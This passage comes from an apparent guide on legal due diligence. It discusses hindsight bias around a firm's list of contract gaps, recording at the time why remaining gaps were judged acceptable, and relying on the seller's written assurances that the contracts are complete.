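Hindsight is a more serious concern. Once a supplier has left, a reference to a missing amendment looks like an obvious warning, and the firm's list of gaps can become evidence against it. A firm that lists 60 gaps and closes 55 may look worse in court than one that never made a list. But having no list is a weak defence when the reference was in the firm's own files. The best protection is to write down, while the deal is still open, why each remaining gap seemed acceptable, and to show the client those reasons. A court can then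 judge the decision on what the lawyers knew at the time, and the client will find it hard to claim that it would have acted differently had it known.

Finally, the seller controls what the buyer sees, and none of the seven steps would find a document that left no trace. The supervising lawyer can still ask how the seller searched, get a written promise that the contracts are complete, and tell the buyer that this point depends on the seller's word.
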